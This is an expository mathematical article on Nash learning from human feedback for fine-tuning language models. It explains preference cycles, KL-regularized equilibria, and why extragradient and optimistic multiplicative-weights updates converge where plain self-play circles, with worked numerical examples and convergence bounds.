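# Optimistic and extragradient updates for Nash learning from human feedback

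## The preference game and its equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a way of fine-tuning a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as an alternative to the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model, which gives every response a single score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. NLHF replaces the score with a game in which two language models each produce a response, and the model whose response people prefer wins. Training aims for the equilibrium of this game, which is a model that no other model beats more than half the time.

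Although this equilibrium is easy to define, a model that simply improves against its own current version, again and again, tends to circle it without settling there. Extragradient and optimistic updates, two techniques from the mathematics of games, stop the circling by basing each update on an estimate of where the next step will lead.

### Policies and preferences

A *policy* π assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The prompt plays little part in the mathematics, so theorists usually fix one and write π(y) for the probability of response y. The simplest kind is a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number, the logit θ_y, for each response:

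π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ exp(θ_y′), with the sum running over all responses y′.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged. Most of the proofs assume a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for each response, but a real language model shares its parameters among all responses.

The game represents human preferences as P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to 1, so P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. Training uses a second model, rather than polling people, to estimate these probabilities. This model is either fitted to human choices or prompted to act as a judge.

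Training starts from a *reference policy* π_ref, usually the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The standard measure of how far a policy has moved from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

which is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π ever produces a response that the reference policy never would.

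### Why one score may not fit

Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Numerical scores put responses in order whatever the formula, so if y₁ scores above y₂ and y₂ above y₃, then y₁ scores above y₃.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member ranks the responses consistently. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three responses, each from best to worst: the first person ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂; the second y₂, y₃, y₁; and the third y₁, y₂, y₃. Two of the three people prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, and no set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences. More generally, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning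 LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, some reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

Liu and colleagues also proved that if at least three annotators each rank n responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast in n. The result still holds when some responses tend to rank higher than others, within bounds. This is weaker evidence that cycles are common than it sounds, because in the second, more realistic setting the pairwise probabilities of the whole population fit Bradley–Terry exactly. The cycles come from majority voting in a finite panel and would become rarer as the panel grew. For real populations, papers on NLHF tend to cite a 1954 study by May. More recently, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined AI judges, which often stand in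 for people in this kind of experiment. It reports non-transitive verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, generally more when the competing models were close in quality, and even more from the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, though both judges are now old.

### The game

In the *preference game*, each player picks a policy and draws a response from it, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer that player's response. If P is the matrix of preference probabilities and the players pick policies π and π′, the first player's payoff is πᵀPπ′. Subtracting one half from every entry gives A = P − 1/2, whose entry for (y, y′) is positive when most people prefer y to y′. Since P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to one, A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). Therefore πᵀAπ = 0 for every π, which means that every policy ties with itself.

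The *Nash policy* is the one whose lowest win probability against any opponent is as high as possible. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that it exists, and the symmetry of the game makes that lowest probability one half. The idea is older than NLHF. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) studied systems that learn from comparisons, such as search engines choosing between two rankings of results, and named this solution the "von Neumann winner". Voting theorists, who call it a maximal lottery, have known of it since the 1960s.

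A Nash policy always exists because policies can randomize over responses. Some mixture beats or ties every response, even when no Condorcet winner (a single response that beats every other) exists. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy always produces it, even if other responses form a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three of four responses beat each other in a circle, but the fourth beats all three with 51 to 53% of the vote, so the Nash policy always produces the fourth.

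To say how far a policy is from equilibrium, one asks what an opponent could gain against it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, write this *duality gap* as

DualGap(π) = max (π′)ᵀAπ − min πᵀAπ′ = 2 · max_y (Aπ)_y,

where the first maximum and the minimum run over all opposing policies π′. The entry (Aπ)_y is the margin above one half by which response y beats π. An opponent who mixes responses earns a weighted average of these margins, so the best opponent can always stick to one response. The factor 2 appears because skew-symmetry makes the two terms equal. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only for a Nash policy.

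### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Response a beats b with probability 0.8, b beats c with probability 0.7, and c beats a with probability 0.6. The matrix A is then:

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| **b** | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **c** | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

(These numbers are a little too cyclic for a population of consistent people. Anyone with a fixed ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so the three probabilities could sum to at most 2, and here they sum to 2.1. At least one person in ten would have to go round the circle alone. The game works the same either way.)

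In a three-way cycle the Nash policy must use all three responses, a property known as *full support*. Every response must then do equally well against it, because the policy could otherwise gain by shifting weight to the better ones. Equally well means exactly even, so Aπ = 0. The first row gives 0.3π(b) = 0.1π(c), so c is three times as likely as b. The second gives 0.3π(a) = 0.2π(c), so a is twice as likely as b. The probabilities have to sum to one, which leaves

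π(a) = 1/3, π(b) = 1/6, π(c) = 1/2.

The policy gives c half the probability, even though a has the most lopsided win, because c is the only response that beats a. The more heavily a beats b, the more probability the policy must give c to keep an opponent that always plays a from winning more than half the time.

The uniform policy puts probability 1/3 on each response. The margins Aπ are then 0.067 for a and −0.033 for b and c. An opponent that always gives response a wins against it 56.7% of the time, and the duality gap is 2 × 0.067, or about 0.13.

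A reward model goes wrong on this example. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that Bradley–Terry training, given unlimited data and a free choice of score for each response, ranks responses by their average win rate against the comparison pool. If the pool is uniform, b and c tie and a scores higher by log 1.5, about 0.41. The model therefore predicts that a beats c 60% of the time, but c actually beats a 60% of the time. A policy that maximizes the score always answers a, and its duality gap is 0.2, larger than the gap from choosing at random.

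The ranking also depends on which answers are in the pool. Adding two paraphrases of c makes b the top scorer, with an average of 0.56 against 0.50 for a, although a still beats b four times out of five. In the Nash policy, the three wordings of c share the probability of one half that c had alone, and the other probabilities stay the same. Dudík and colleagues counted this among the advantages of their winner, and it matters more for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways.

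### The KL penalty and the bias it brings

Most NLHF algorithms do not play this *original game*. They play a *regularized game*, in which each player pays for moving away from the reference policy:

V_β(π₁, π₂) = π₁ᵀPπ₂ − β KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β KL(π₂‖π_ref).

The weight β controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues had two reasons for this penalty. A preference model is likely to be most accurate on responses like those it saw in training, which often came from the reference policy. Developers may also want to stay close to a model they already know to be safe.

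Against a fixed opponent π₂, the best reply in this game has a simple form. It multiplies each reference probability π_ref(y) by exp((Pπ₂)_y / β) and rescales, so responses that do well against the opponent become more likely. At equilibrium, as Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, put it, the policy is a best response to itself. In logits this reads

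θ = θ_ref + Pπ/β,

with π the policy that θ defines, so the unknown sits on both sides. (Using A in place of P only adds a constant to every logit.) Munos and colleagues proved that exactly one policy solves it. The original game offers no such guarantee: if two responses are so alike that nobody can tell them apart, every way of dividing probability between them is equally good. Economists call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, and Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe it as the common target of the main algorithms in this line.

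It is generally not the Nash policy. Against the Nash policy of the example every response wins exactly half the time, so nothing is left to distinguish the responses except the penalty, and the best reply is to go straight back to the reference policy. The two equilibria can therefore coincide only if the reference policy was the Nash policy to begin with. Here is what the fixed-point equation gives when the reference policy is uniform:

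| β | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | duality gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash policy) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0.487 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 0.127 |

At β = 0.1, an opponent who always answers *a* beats the policy 52.2% of the time. At β = 1, the policy is still close to the reference. As β shrinks, the share of *a* rises from a third to well above that, then falls again.

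The difference between the two equilibria is the *regularization bias*. *The Harder Path* (2026), which studies learning in zero-sum games generally, states that the loss this bias causes in the original game is at most proportional to the weight of the penalty. For the KL penalty, this follows from the fixed-point equation, in which the margin by which response y beats the equilibrium policy equals β times log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π‖π_ref). A smaller β lowers this bound but can slow convergence. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that their algorithm converges faster with a stronger penalty.

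Whether the bias is a defect depends on the goal. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, object that the regularized equilibrium no longer guarantees winning at least half the time against every rival, which was the game's original attraction. This objection is strong if the preference model is accurate about those rivals. If the model is unreliable far from the reference policy, the guarantee partly reflects the model's errors, and some bias may be worth accepting. Removing the bias also requires extra iterations or stronger assumptions.

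### The last policy or the average

Training produces a sequence of policies, and a convergence theorem may cover their average or the *last iterate*, the policy left after the final update. For plain self-play in the original game, the classical theorems cover only the average. Small tables of probabilities can be averaged directly, but averaging the policies of language models means keeping every model from training. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call the storage and computation prohibitive, and Liu and colleagues write in *COMAL* that they know of nobody who has done it. Picking a stored model at random for each prompt would sample correctly from the average with less computation, but it would still require storing every model. Averaging the networks' weights takes much less storage and computation, and Munos and colleagues tried a version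 of it. But a network's output probabilities are not linear in its weights, so the network with averaged weights is in general a different policy from the average that the theorems cover.

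## Why plain self-play circles and how a look-ahead step stops it

Plain self-play repeatedly measures how each response fares against the current policy, then shifts probability towards the responses that win. This kind of greedy improvement works when the objective is fixed, as in minimizing a fixed loss, but in the preference game every change to the policy also changes its opponent. If response a gains probability, responses that beat a become better choices, and in a preference cycle every response is beaten by another.

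### Monotone, but only just

A *variational inequality* is the problem of finding a point from which no permitted move helps. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, used it to study image generators that learn from a contest between two networks, where training also tends to go round in circles. Let Ω be the set of permitted points, and let F(ω) be the direction in which the players' losses rise fastest at the point ω. The problem is to find ω* in Ω such that

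F(ω*)ᵀ(ω − ω*) ≥ 0 for every ω in Ω.

With a single loss, this is the usual first-order condition for a minimum. With two players, F stacks their gradients. The preference game needs only one gradient because the players are symmetric and, as Zhou and colleagues point out, one policy can represent both. Losses are negative payoffs, so F(π) = −Aπ. Since π*ᵀAπ* = 0, the condition becomes πᵀAπ* ≤ 0 for every policy π. This means that no policy beats π*, so the solutions are exactly the Nash policies.

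How easy the problem is depends on how F changes from point to point. F is *monotone* if

(F(ω) − F(ω′))ᵀ(ω − ω′) ≥ 0 for all ω and ω′,

and *strongly monotone* if the left side is at least μ‖ω − ω′‖² for some fixed μ > 0. These are the counterparts, for games, of a convex loss and of a loss curved like a bowl. *The Harder Path* recalls two classical facts: every zero-sum matrix game gives a monotone F, and strong monotonicity is enough for the last iterate to converge at a linear rate.

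For the preference game, the left side is −(π − π′)ᵀA(π − π′), which is zero for every pair of policies because A is skew-symmetric. The game is therefore monotone, but the inequality fails for every μ > 0.

If π′ is a Nash policy π* with full support, then Aπ* = 0, and the same calculation gives (Aπ)ᵀ(π − π*) = 0. The payoff vector Aπ, which is the direction of improvement, is therefore perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the current policy and has no component pointing inwards. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) base their analysis on a weighted form of this property, which defines a wider class of games with any number of players. Infinitely small steps perpendicular to the radius trace a circle, but a step of any finite length follows the tangent and lands outside the circle.

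Plain self-play circles only when the equilibrium mixes responses, as it does for prompts whose best responses form a cycle. If one response beats every other, it has a positive margin against any policy that sometimes answers differently, so plain self-play with small enough steps converges to it.

### The smallest game that rotates

Theorists usually study the rotation in a game with two numbers instead of two policies. One player chooses x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The only solution is x = y = 0. A plain gradient step moves both at once:

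x ← x − ηy,  y ← y + ηx.

After one step, the squared distance to the solution is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). At η = 0.1, the point circles the solution once in about 63 steps and ends 1.37 times as far from it as it started. After a hundred steps, the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. A smaller η slows the spiral, but the distance still grows at every step for any η > 0.

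The players do better if they take turns, so that y responds to the x just chosen. Gidel and colleagues prove that the point then stays within a bounded distance of the solution but never approaches it. Self-play with one policy cannot alternate updates this way because there is no second policy.

A penalty can supply the missing pull toward the solution. Adding (μ/2)x² − (μ/2)y² to the payoff makes F strongly monotone, and a plain step then multiplies the squared distance to the solution by (1 − ημ)² + η². This factor is below one when η < 2μ/(1 + μ²), so a weak penalty works only with small steps. The KL penalty of the regularized game acts in much the same way, but it also moves the solution, whereas this toy penalty leaves it at zero.

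The *proximal point method* gets the inward pull without changing the game. Its step uses the gradient at the point where the step will end:

x⁺ = x − ηy⁺,  y⁺ = y + ηx⁺.

The new point appears on both sides of the update, so each step requires solving an equation. In this game the solution is easy to compute, by taking the plain step and then dividing both coordinates by 1 + η². Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1/(1 + η²), whatever the size of η. In a harder game, finding the new point may take as much work as finding the equilibrium.

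The *extragradient* method guesses that point. It takes a trial step from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), measures the gradient there, returns to (x, y), and takes the real step with the gradient from the trial point:

x ← x − η(y + ηx),  y ← y + η(x − ηy).

Collecting terms gives (1 − η²)x − ηy and (1 − η²)y + ηx, so each update multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. This factor is below 1 whenever 0 < η < 1.

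It is easier to see what the trial step contributes if one writes the pair as a complex number z = x + iy. Multiplying by i turns a point through a quarter circle, so a plain step multiplies z by 1 + iη. The proximal step satisfies z⁺ = z + iηz⁺, so it multiplies z by

1/(1 − iη) = 1 + iη − η² − iη³ + …

Each extragradient step multiplies z by 1 + iη(1 + iη) = 1 + iη − η². This matches the first three terms of the proximal series, while a plain step matches only the first two. The third term, −η², pulls z inward.

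Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019) show in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* that for any smooth payoff, not only xy, an extragradient step differs from the proximal step by an error that vanishes faster than η². They prove the same for the *optimistic* update, which avoids the second gradient measurement by replacing the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This combination equals the next gradient if the gradient changes by the same amount again.

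### How fast the optimistic update converges

On xy, the optimistic update is

z_(t+1) = (1 + 2iη)z_t − iηz_(t−1).

Each point depends on the two before it, so no single multiplier describes a step from an arbitrary start. The standard method is to look for solutions of the form z_t = λᵗ. Substituting this in gives λ² − (1 + 2iη)λ + iη = 0. The terms in iη cancel under the square root, leaving

λ = ½(1 + 2iη ± √(1 − 4η²)).

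For η below ½, the root with the plus sign is larger and soon dominates. Its squared size is ¼[(1 + √(1 − 4η²))² + 4η²] = ½(1 + √(1 − 4η²)). de Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, obtain this factor for payoff matrices of any size and prove that it can't be made smaller. They also find the limit on the step size, which here is η < 1/√3, or about 0.58.

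For small η the squared factor is roughly 1 − η² − η⁴, so it agrees with the extragradient and proximal factors up to the η² term. The methods compare as follows at η = 0.1:

| Method | Factor on squared distance, per step | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 200 gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 + η² | 1.64 | 2.70 |
| Extragradient | 1 − η² + η⁴ | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | ½(1 + √(1 − 4η²)) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
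| Proximal point | 1/(1 + η²) | 0.61 | (solves an equation at each step) |

(The optimistic entries are powers of the dominant root. A run that starts from two identical points ends about 1% farther out, at 0.61 and 0.37.)

The three convergent methods perform almost identically per step. They differ in the last column because extragradient uses two evaluations per step and so takes only 100 steps in 200 evaluations. Extragradient can take larger steps, but tuning η does not close the gap on this game. After two evaluations, extragradient with its best step size, η ≈ 0.71, leaves 87% of the distance, while the optimistic update with η near ½ leaves about half.

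Games with more dimensions can contain several rotations at different speeds. In de Montbrun and Renault's analysis, the fastest rotation limits the step size η, and the slowest determines how long convergence takes. If the fastest is ten times as fast as the slowest, a step size that halves the fast component about every two steps takes about 550 steps to halve the slow one. Mokhtari and colleagues tested a ten-dimensional problem with the same ratio. Extragradient and the optimistic update both converged at a linear rate, and the proximal point method converged faster. Plain steps diverge on problems of this kind.

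### Where the methods come from

These methods are much older than language models. Martinet introduced the proximal point method in 1970, and Rockafellar analysed it for games of this kind in 1976. Korpelevich published the extragradient method the same year. According to Gidel and colleagues, Korpelevich credited the underlying idea to Polyak, who in 1963 had proposed extrapolated "prices" to give "stability". In 1980, Popov found the version that reuses old gradients.

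Ordinary gradient steps use Euclidean distance, which suits x and y but not probabilities. *Mirror descent* follows the payoff while keeping the new point near the old one under another measure of distance, such as the KL divergence. Nemirovski's Mirror Prox (2004) later built the extragradient method from mirror-descent steps. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) recounts that Nemirovski first analysed the idealized proximal method and then derived Mirror Prox from it. Extragradient was therefore viewed as an approximation to the proximal method from the start of this line of work.

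Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013) gave the optimistic update its general mirror-descent form for online learning, in which a learner makes repeated decisions before seeing the loss from each. Chiang and colleagues had studied a special case a year earlier. Researchers working on image generators later rediscovered the update. Gidel and colleagues derived a version from the extragradient method, called it "extrapolation from the past", and showed that it is the same as the optimistic update when there are no constraints.

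### The same steps on a policy's logits

For the preference game, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, write plain self-play as a mirror-descent step. The next policy is the π that maximizes

πᵀPπ_t − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

The solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(η(Pπ_t)_y) and rescales. On the logits of a tabular policy this is simply addition:

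θ_(t+1) = θ_t + ηPπ_t.

Game theorists call this update multiplicative weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of its policies approaches equilibrium, with a duality gap that falls like 1/√T over T steps. They warn that the last policy may not converge without KL terms in the game.

The proximal point step replaces π_t with π_(t+1) on the right-hand side:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + ηPπ_(t+1).

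This is the same fixed-point equation that defines the equilibrium of the regularized game, with the current policy as the reference policy and a penalty of weight 1/η. One exact proximal step therefore requires solving a whole regularized game. For this reason, *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025), which applies the proximal method to a game that already has a KL penalty, calls the method conceptual rather than practical. It describes Mirror Prox as a way to approximate the method in two steps. Valko, one of the originators of NLHF, likewise presented Mirror Prox to mathematicians as an approximate proximal method for aligning language models in the 2025 talk *Nash and Nemirovski walk into a bar*.

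In logits, the two steps of Mirror Prox are

θ′ = θ_t + ηPπ_t,  θ_(t+1) = θ_t + ηPπ′,

where π′ is the policy that θ′ defines. The second step starts again from θ_t. Continuing from θ′ would amount to two plain steps.

The optimistic version also keeps two sets of logits in its usual form. It forms the policy π_t by adding ηPπ_(t−1), the forecast, to a base θ′_t. After measuring Pπ_t, it updates the base itself, θ′_(t+1) = θ′_t + ηPπ_t. Eliminating the base leaves one line,

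θ_(t+1) = θ_t + 2ηPπ_t − ηPπ_(t−1),

which is *optimistic multiplicative weights* (OMWU). It needs one new payoff measurement per step and a record of the previous one.

### Why looking ahead works for policies

For policies, KL(π*‖π) takes over the role of squared distance. Suppose the Nash policy π* has full support, and an update adds ηg to the logits, where g = Aπ̃ is the vector of margins against some policy π̃. (As before, A can stand in for P.) In terms of the logits,

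KL(π*‖π) = constant − π*ᵀθ + log Σ exp(θ_y).

The update leaves the middle term alone, because π*ᵀAπ̃ = 0. Only the last term moves, and the divergence changes by exactly

log Σ π_t(y) exp(ηg_y) ≈ η π_tᵀg + ½η² Var(g),

where the variance is over responses drawn from π_t.

In plain self-play, g contains the margins against π_t. A policy ties with itself, so the first term on the right is zero and the divergence rises by about ½η² Var(g). The exact change is never negative, because the exponential function is convex. So when the equilibrium has full support, no plain step of any size brings the policy closer to π* in this divergence.

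Extragradient computes its margins against the trial policy π′. The trial step moved probability towards the responses that were winning against π_t, so π_t loses to π′ by about η Var(Aπ_t). The first term is therefore about −η² Var(Aπ_t), which is twice the size of the second term and has the opposite sign. To leading order, the divergence falls by ½η² Var(Aπ_t), the same amount by which it rises under plain self-play.

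The optimistic update works for the same reason, but the proof has to control the error in the forecast. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that when OMWU takes small enough steps, the divergence falls at every step after the first, by between η²/20 and 5η²/4 times the variance. The variance is small when a policy gives nearly all its probability to one response, so convergence can be very slow near the edge of the set of policies.

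Plain self-play moves toward the edge. In their paper on harmonic games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that, within any fixed divergence from a full-support equilibrium, small plain steps move away at a geometric rate. The theorem applies to self-play with one policy, because two players who start with the same policy see the same payoffs and stay identical. Sampling seems to make the problem worse. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras have each player sample a move and update on the payoffs against the opponent's sampled move, which is closer to how a language model trains. They prove that the players drift away from equilibrium and, in the limit, play pure strategies, each using a single response at a time. Their players sample separately, so the result carries over to self-play only by analogy.

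### Ten steps on three responses

Near its Nash policy, (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), the example with responses a, b and c behaves like the xy game. Linearizing the logit update there gives a pure rotation of 0.1 radians per unit of η, so a step size of η in the preference game acts like η/10 in the xy game, and η = 1 would reproduce the table above.

The runs below use η = 4 because the movement over ten steps at η = 1 would be hard to see. This step size is larger than the convergence proofs allow, but below the value of about 5.8 at which the optimistic update becomes unstable around this equilibrium. All three runs start from the uniform policy.

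A plain step multiplies the uniform policy's margins, 0.067 for a and −0.033 for b and c, by four and adds them to the logits, which gives (0.427, 0.286, 0.286). Extragradient takes the same step as a trial, then measures the margins again against the resulting policy. That policy favours a, so the margin of b, which loses heavily to a, falls to −0.071, while the margin of c, the only response that beats a, rises to −0.015. Applying these new margins to the uniform policy gives (0.426, 0.255, 0.319). Response a gains almost as much as in the plain step, but c is already more probable than b.

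OMWU has no previous payoff on its first step, so it uses the current one twice, and the step is a plain one. The look-ahead begins with the second step. The table shows KL(π*‖π), the divergence from the Nash policy, as each run proceeds:

| Steps | Plain self-play | Extragradient | OMWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.072 | 0.106 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.182 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
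| 10 | 0.252 | 0.024 | 0.022 |

Under plain self-play, the divergence has nearly tripled. The policy is (0.60, 0.05, 0.36) after five steps and (0.24, 0.02, 0.74) after ten. The most likely answer has changed from a to c, and the probability of b has fallen to 0.02, when it should be one sixth. The model's preferred answer would therefore depend on when training stopped. The other two runs end close to each other, at (0.25, 0.15, 0.60) for extragradient and (0.24, 0.16, 0.59) for OMWU.

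Comparing the methods by payoff measurements instead of steps favours OMWU, as it did on xy. Extragradient uses two measurements per step and OMWU uses one, so with ten measurements extragradient takes five steps and reaches 0.042, while OMWU takes ten and reaches 0.022. OMWU's poor first step has little effect on its final result.

In the extragradient run, the duality gap falls from 0.133 to 0.032 after seven steps, then rises to 0.094 by the tenth, even though the divergence falls at every step. The gap rises because the policy is spiralling in towards the equilibrium, and an opponent can exploit it more easily at some points on the spiral than at others. A win rate measured at only a few checkpoints could therefore make a converging run look as if it were getting worse.

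## Extragradient updates in the regularized game

The runs on three responses had no KL penalty. Adding one changes the update in a single respect: each step also pulls the logits part of the way back towards those of the reference policy. A mirror-descent step in the regularized game, with payoffs measured against some policy π̃, is

θ_(t+1) = (1 − ηβ)θ_t + ηβθ_ref + ηPπ̃.

Plain self-play sets π̃ = π_t. The extragradient version comes from *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021), which studies zero-sum games in general rather than language models in particular.

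### One policy instead of two

Cen and colleagues give each player its own set of moves and allow any payoff matrix. Their penalty is an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Their "predictive update" is an extragradient update in which each player measures payoffs first against the other's current policy and then against its trial policy.

That makes four policies to keep track of. In the preference game one current policy and one trial policy are enough, because the players are symmetric. Zhou and colleagues use this symmetry, and allow any reference policy, in Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO). Its two half-steps are

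θ′ = (1 − ηβ)θ_t + ηβθ_ref + ηPπ_t,

θ_(t+1) = (1 − ηβ)θ_t + ηβθ_ref + ηPπ′,

where π′ is the policy that θ′ defines. The two lines differ only in the policy against which the payoffs are measured.

In textbook Mirror Prox, the second half-step would contain −ηβ(θ′ − θ_ref) where EGPO has −ηβ(θ_t − θ_ref). Cen and colleagues use θ_t in the penalty because it gives a simpler formula and a cleaner proof. This loses little, since the penalty pulls towards the same point whatever the opponent does and so doesn't contribute to the rotation.

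### Why the divergence shrinks by 1 − ηβ

Write π_β for the equilibrium of the regularized game and θ_β for its logits, which satisfy θ_β = θ_ref + Pπ_β/β. Using this equation to eliminate θ_ref from the second half-step gives

θ_(t+1) − (1 − ηβ)θ_t − ηβθ_β = ηP(π′ − π_β).

Now take the inner product of both sides with π′ − π_β. The right side becomes η(π′ − π_β)ᵀP(π′ − π_β), which is zero for the same reason that every policy ties with itself. On the left, logits equal log-probabilities up to a constant, and the constants drop out because the entries of π′ − π_β sum to zero. Collecting the logarithms into divergences leaves an exact identity:

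KL(π_β‖π_(t+1)) = (1 − ηβ)KL(π_β‖π_t) − (1 − ηβ)KL(π′‖π_t) − ηβKL(π′‖π_β) + KL(π′‖π_(t+1)).

The first term on the right gives the result we want, and the next two can only tighten the bound. The last term is the forecast error, which measures how far the trial policy was from the policy that the real step produced.

In the proximal method, the forecast π′ is exactly π_(t+1), so the last term vanishes and each step multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − ηβ for any η up to 1/β. Cen and colleagues prove this for their "implicit update" before turning to methods that can be run. At η = 1/β, the proximal method reaches the equilibrium in one step.

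For extragradient, the forecast error has to be small enough for the helpful terms to cover it. The two half-steps differ only in their payoffs, so

KL(π′‖π_(t+1)) + KL(π_(t+1)‖π′) = η(π′ − π_(t+1))ᵀP(π_t − π′).

Let m be the largest entry of the payoff matrix in absolute value. The right side is at most ηm times the product of the two ℓ₁ distances, where the ℓ₁ distance between two policies is the sum of the absolute differences of their probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds a squared ℓ₁ distance by twice the KL divergence, so the right side is also at most

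ηm KL(π_(t+1)‖π′) + ηm KL(π′‖π_t).

If ηm ≤ 1 − ηβ, the term KL(π_(t+1)‖π′) on the left covers the first of these, and the term −(1 − ηβ)KL(π′‖π_t) in the identity covers the second. What remains is

KL(π_β‖π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − ηβ)KL(π_β‖π_t), for every η ≤ 1/(β + m).

The argument works because the forecast error is small compared with the distance the trial step covered. The limit on η does not shrink to zero as β does.

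### EGPO's theorem and its noise floor

Zhou and colleagues prove more than this, because they also allow for errors in the measured payoffs. They assume that each entry of Pπ_t and Pπ′ comes with a random error that averages zero, is independent between responses, and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance of about σ² (the technical term is sub-Gaussian). Let |Y| be the number of possible responses. Their Theorem 1 holds for any starting policy π_0 and any step size

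η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1).

It bounds six expected quantities after T updates. In the table, n is |Y|, D₀ is the initial divergence KL(π_β‖π_0), and S is σ² log(3n). π′_T is the trial policy computed from π_T, and DualGap_β is the duality gap of the regularized game. Each bound is the sum of the two entries in its row.

| Quantity | Part that shrinks | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π_β‖π_T) | D₀(1 − ηβ)^T | 4S/β |
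| KL(π_T‖π_β) | (2/(ηβ)) D₀(1 − ηβ)^T | 8S/(ηβ²) |
| DualGap_β(π_T) | (2n²/β + 4/η) D₀(1 − ηβ)^T | (8n²/β² + 16/(ηβ)) S |
| KL(π_β‖π′_T) | 2D₀(1 − ηβ)^T | 8S/β |
| KL(π′_T‖π_β) | (1/(ηβ)) D₀(1 − ηβ)^(T+1) | 4S/(ηβ²) |
| DualGap_β(π′_T) | (4n²/β + 2/η) D₀(1 − ηβ)^T | (16n²/β² + 8/(ηβ)) S |

When payoffs are exact, σ² is zero, so the floors disappear and all six quantities converge linearly. Noise doesn't change the rate, but the guarantee stops improving at the floor. The theorem applies to the last iterate in both cases.

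The floor 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β can be high. Suppose there are ten responses, β = 0.01, and training estimates each entry of Pπ from a single vote between that response and one drawn from π. Then σ² = 1/4 and the floor is about 340. A run that starts from a uniform reference policy has an initial divergence of at most log 10, or 2.3, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it. Averaging k votes divides the floor by k, so lowering it to a hundredth of 2.3 takes about 15,000 votes per response in every half-step.

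This floor doesn't depend on η, although smaller steps normally average out more noise. This is because the proof bounds the product of the payoff error and the movement π_(t+1) − π′ by half the sum of their squares, which gives both the same weight. Weighting the two squares differently, with the rest of the proof unchanged, gives a floor of 8ησ² log(3|Y|)/β. In the example, this is about a tenth of the published floor at the largest permitted step, so about 1,400 votes would be enough. Reducing η lowers the new floor proportionally, but the shrinking part then takes proportionally more steps.

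### Where the number of responses comes in

The limit on η is a more serious problem than the floor. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token responses. The theorem would then permit a step size of about 10⁻⁴⁵, at which the policy would never visibly change.

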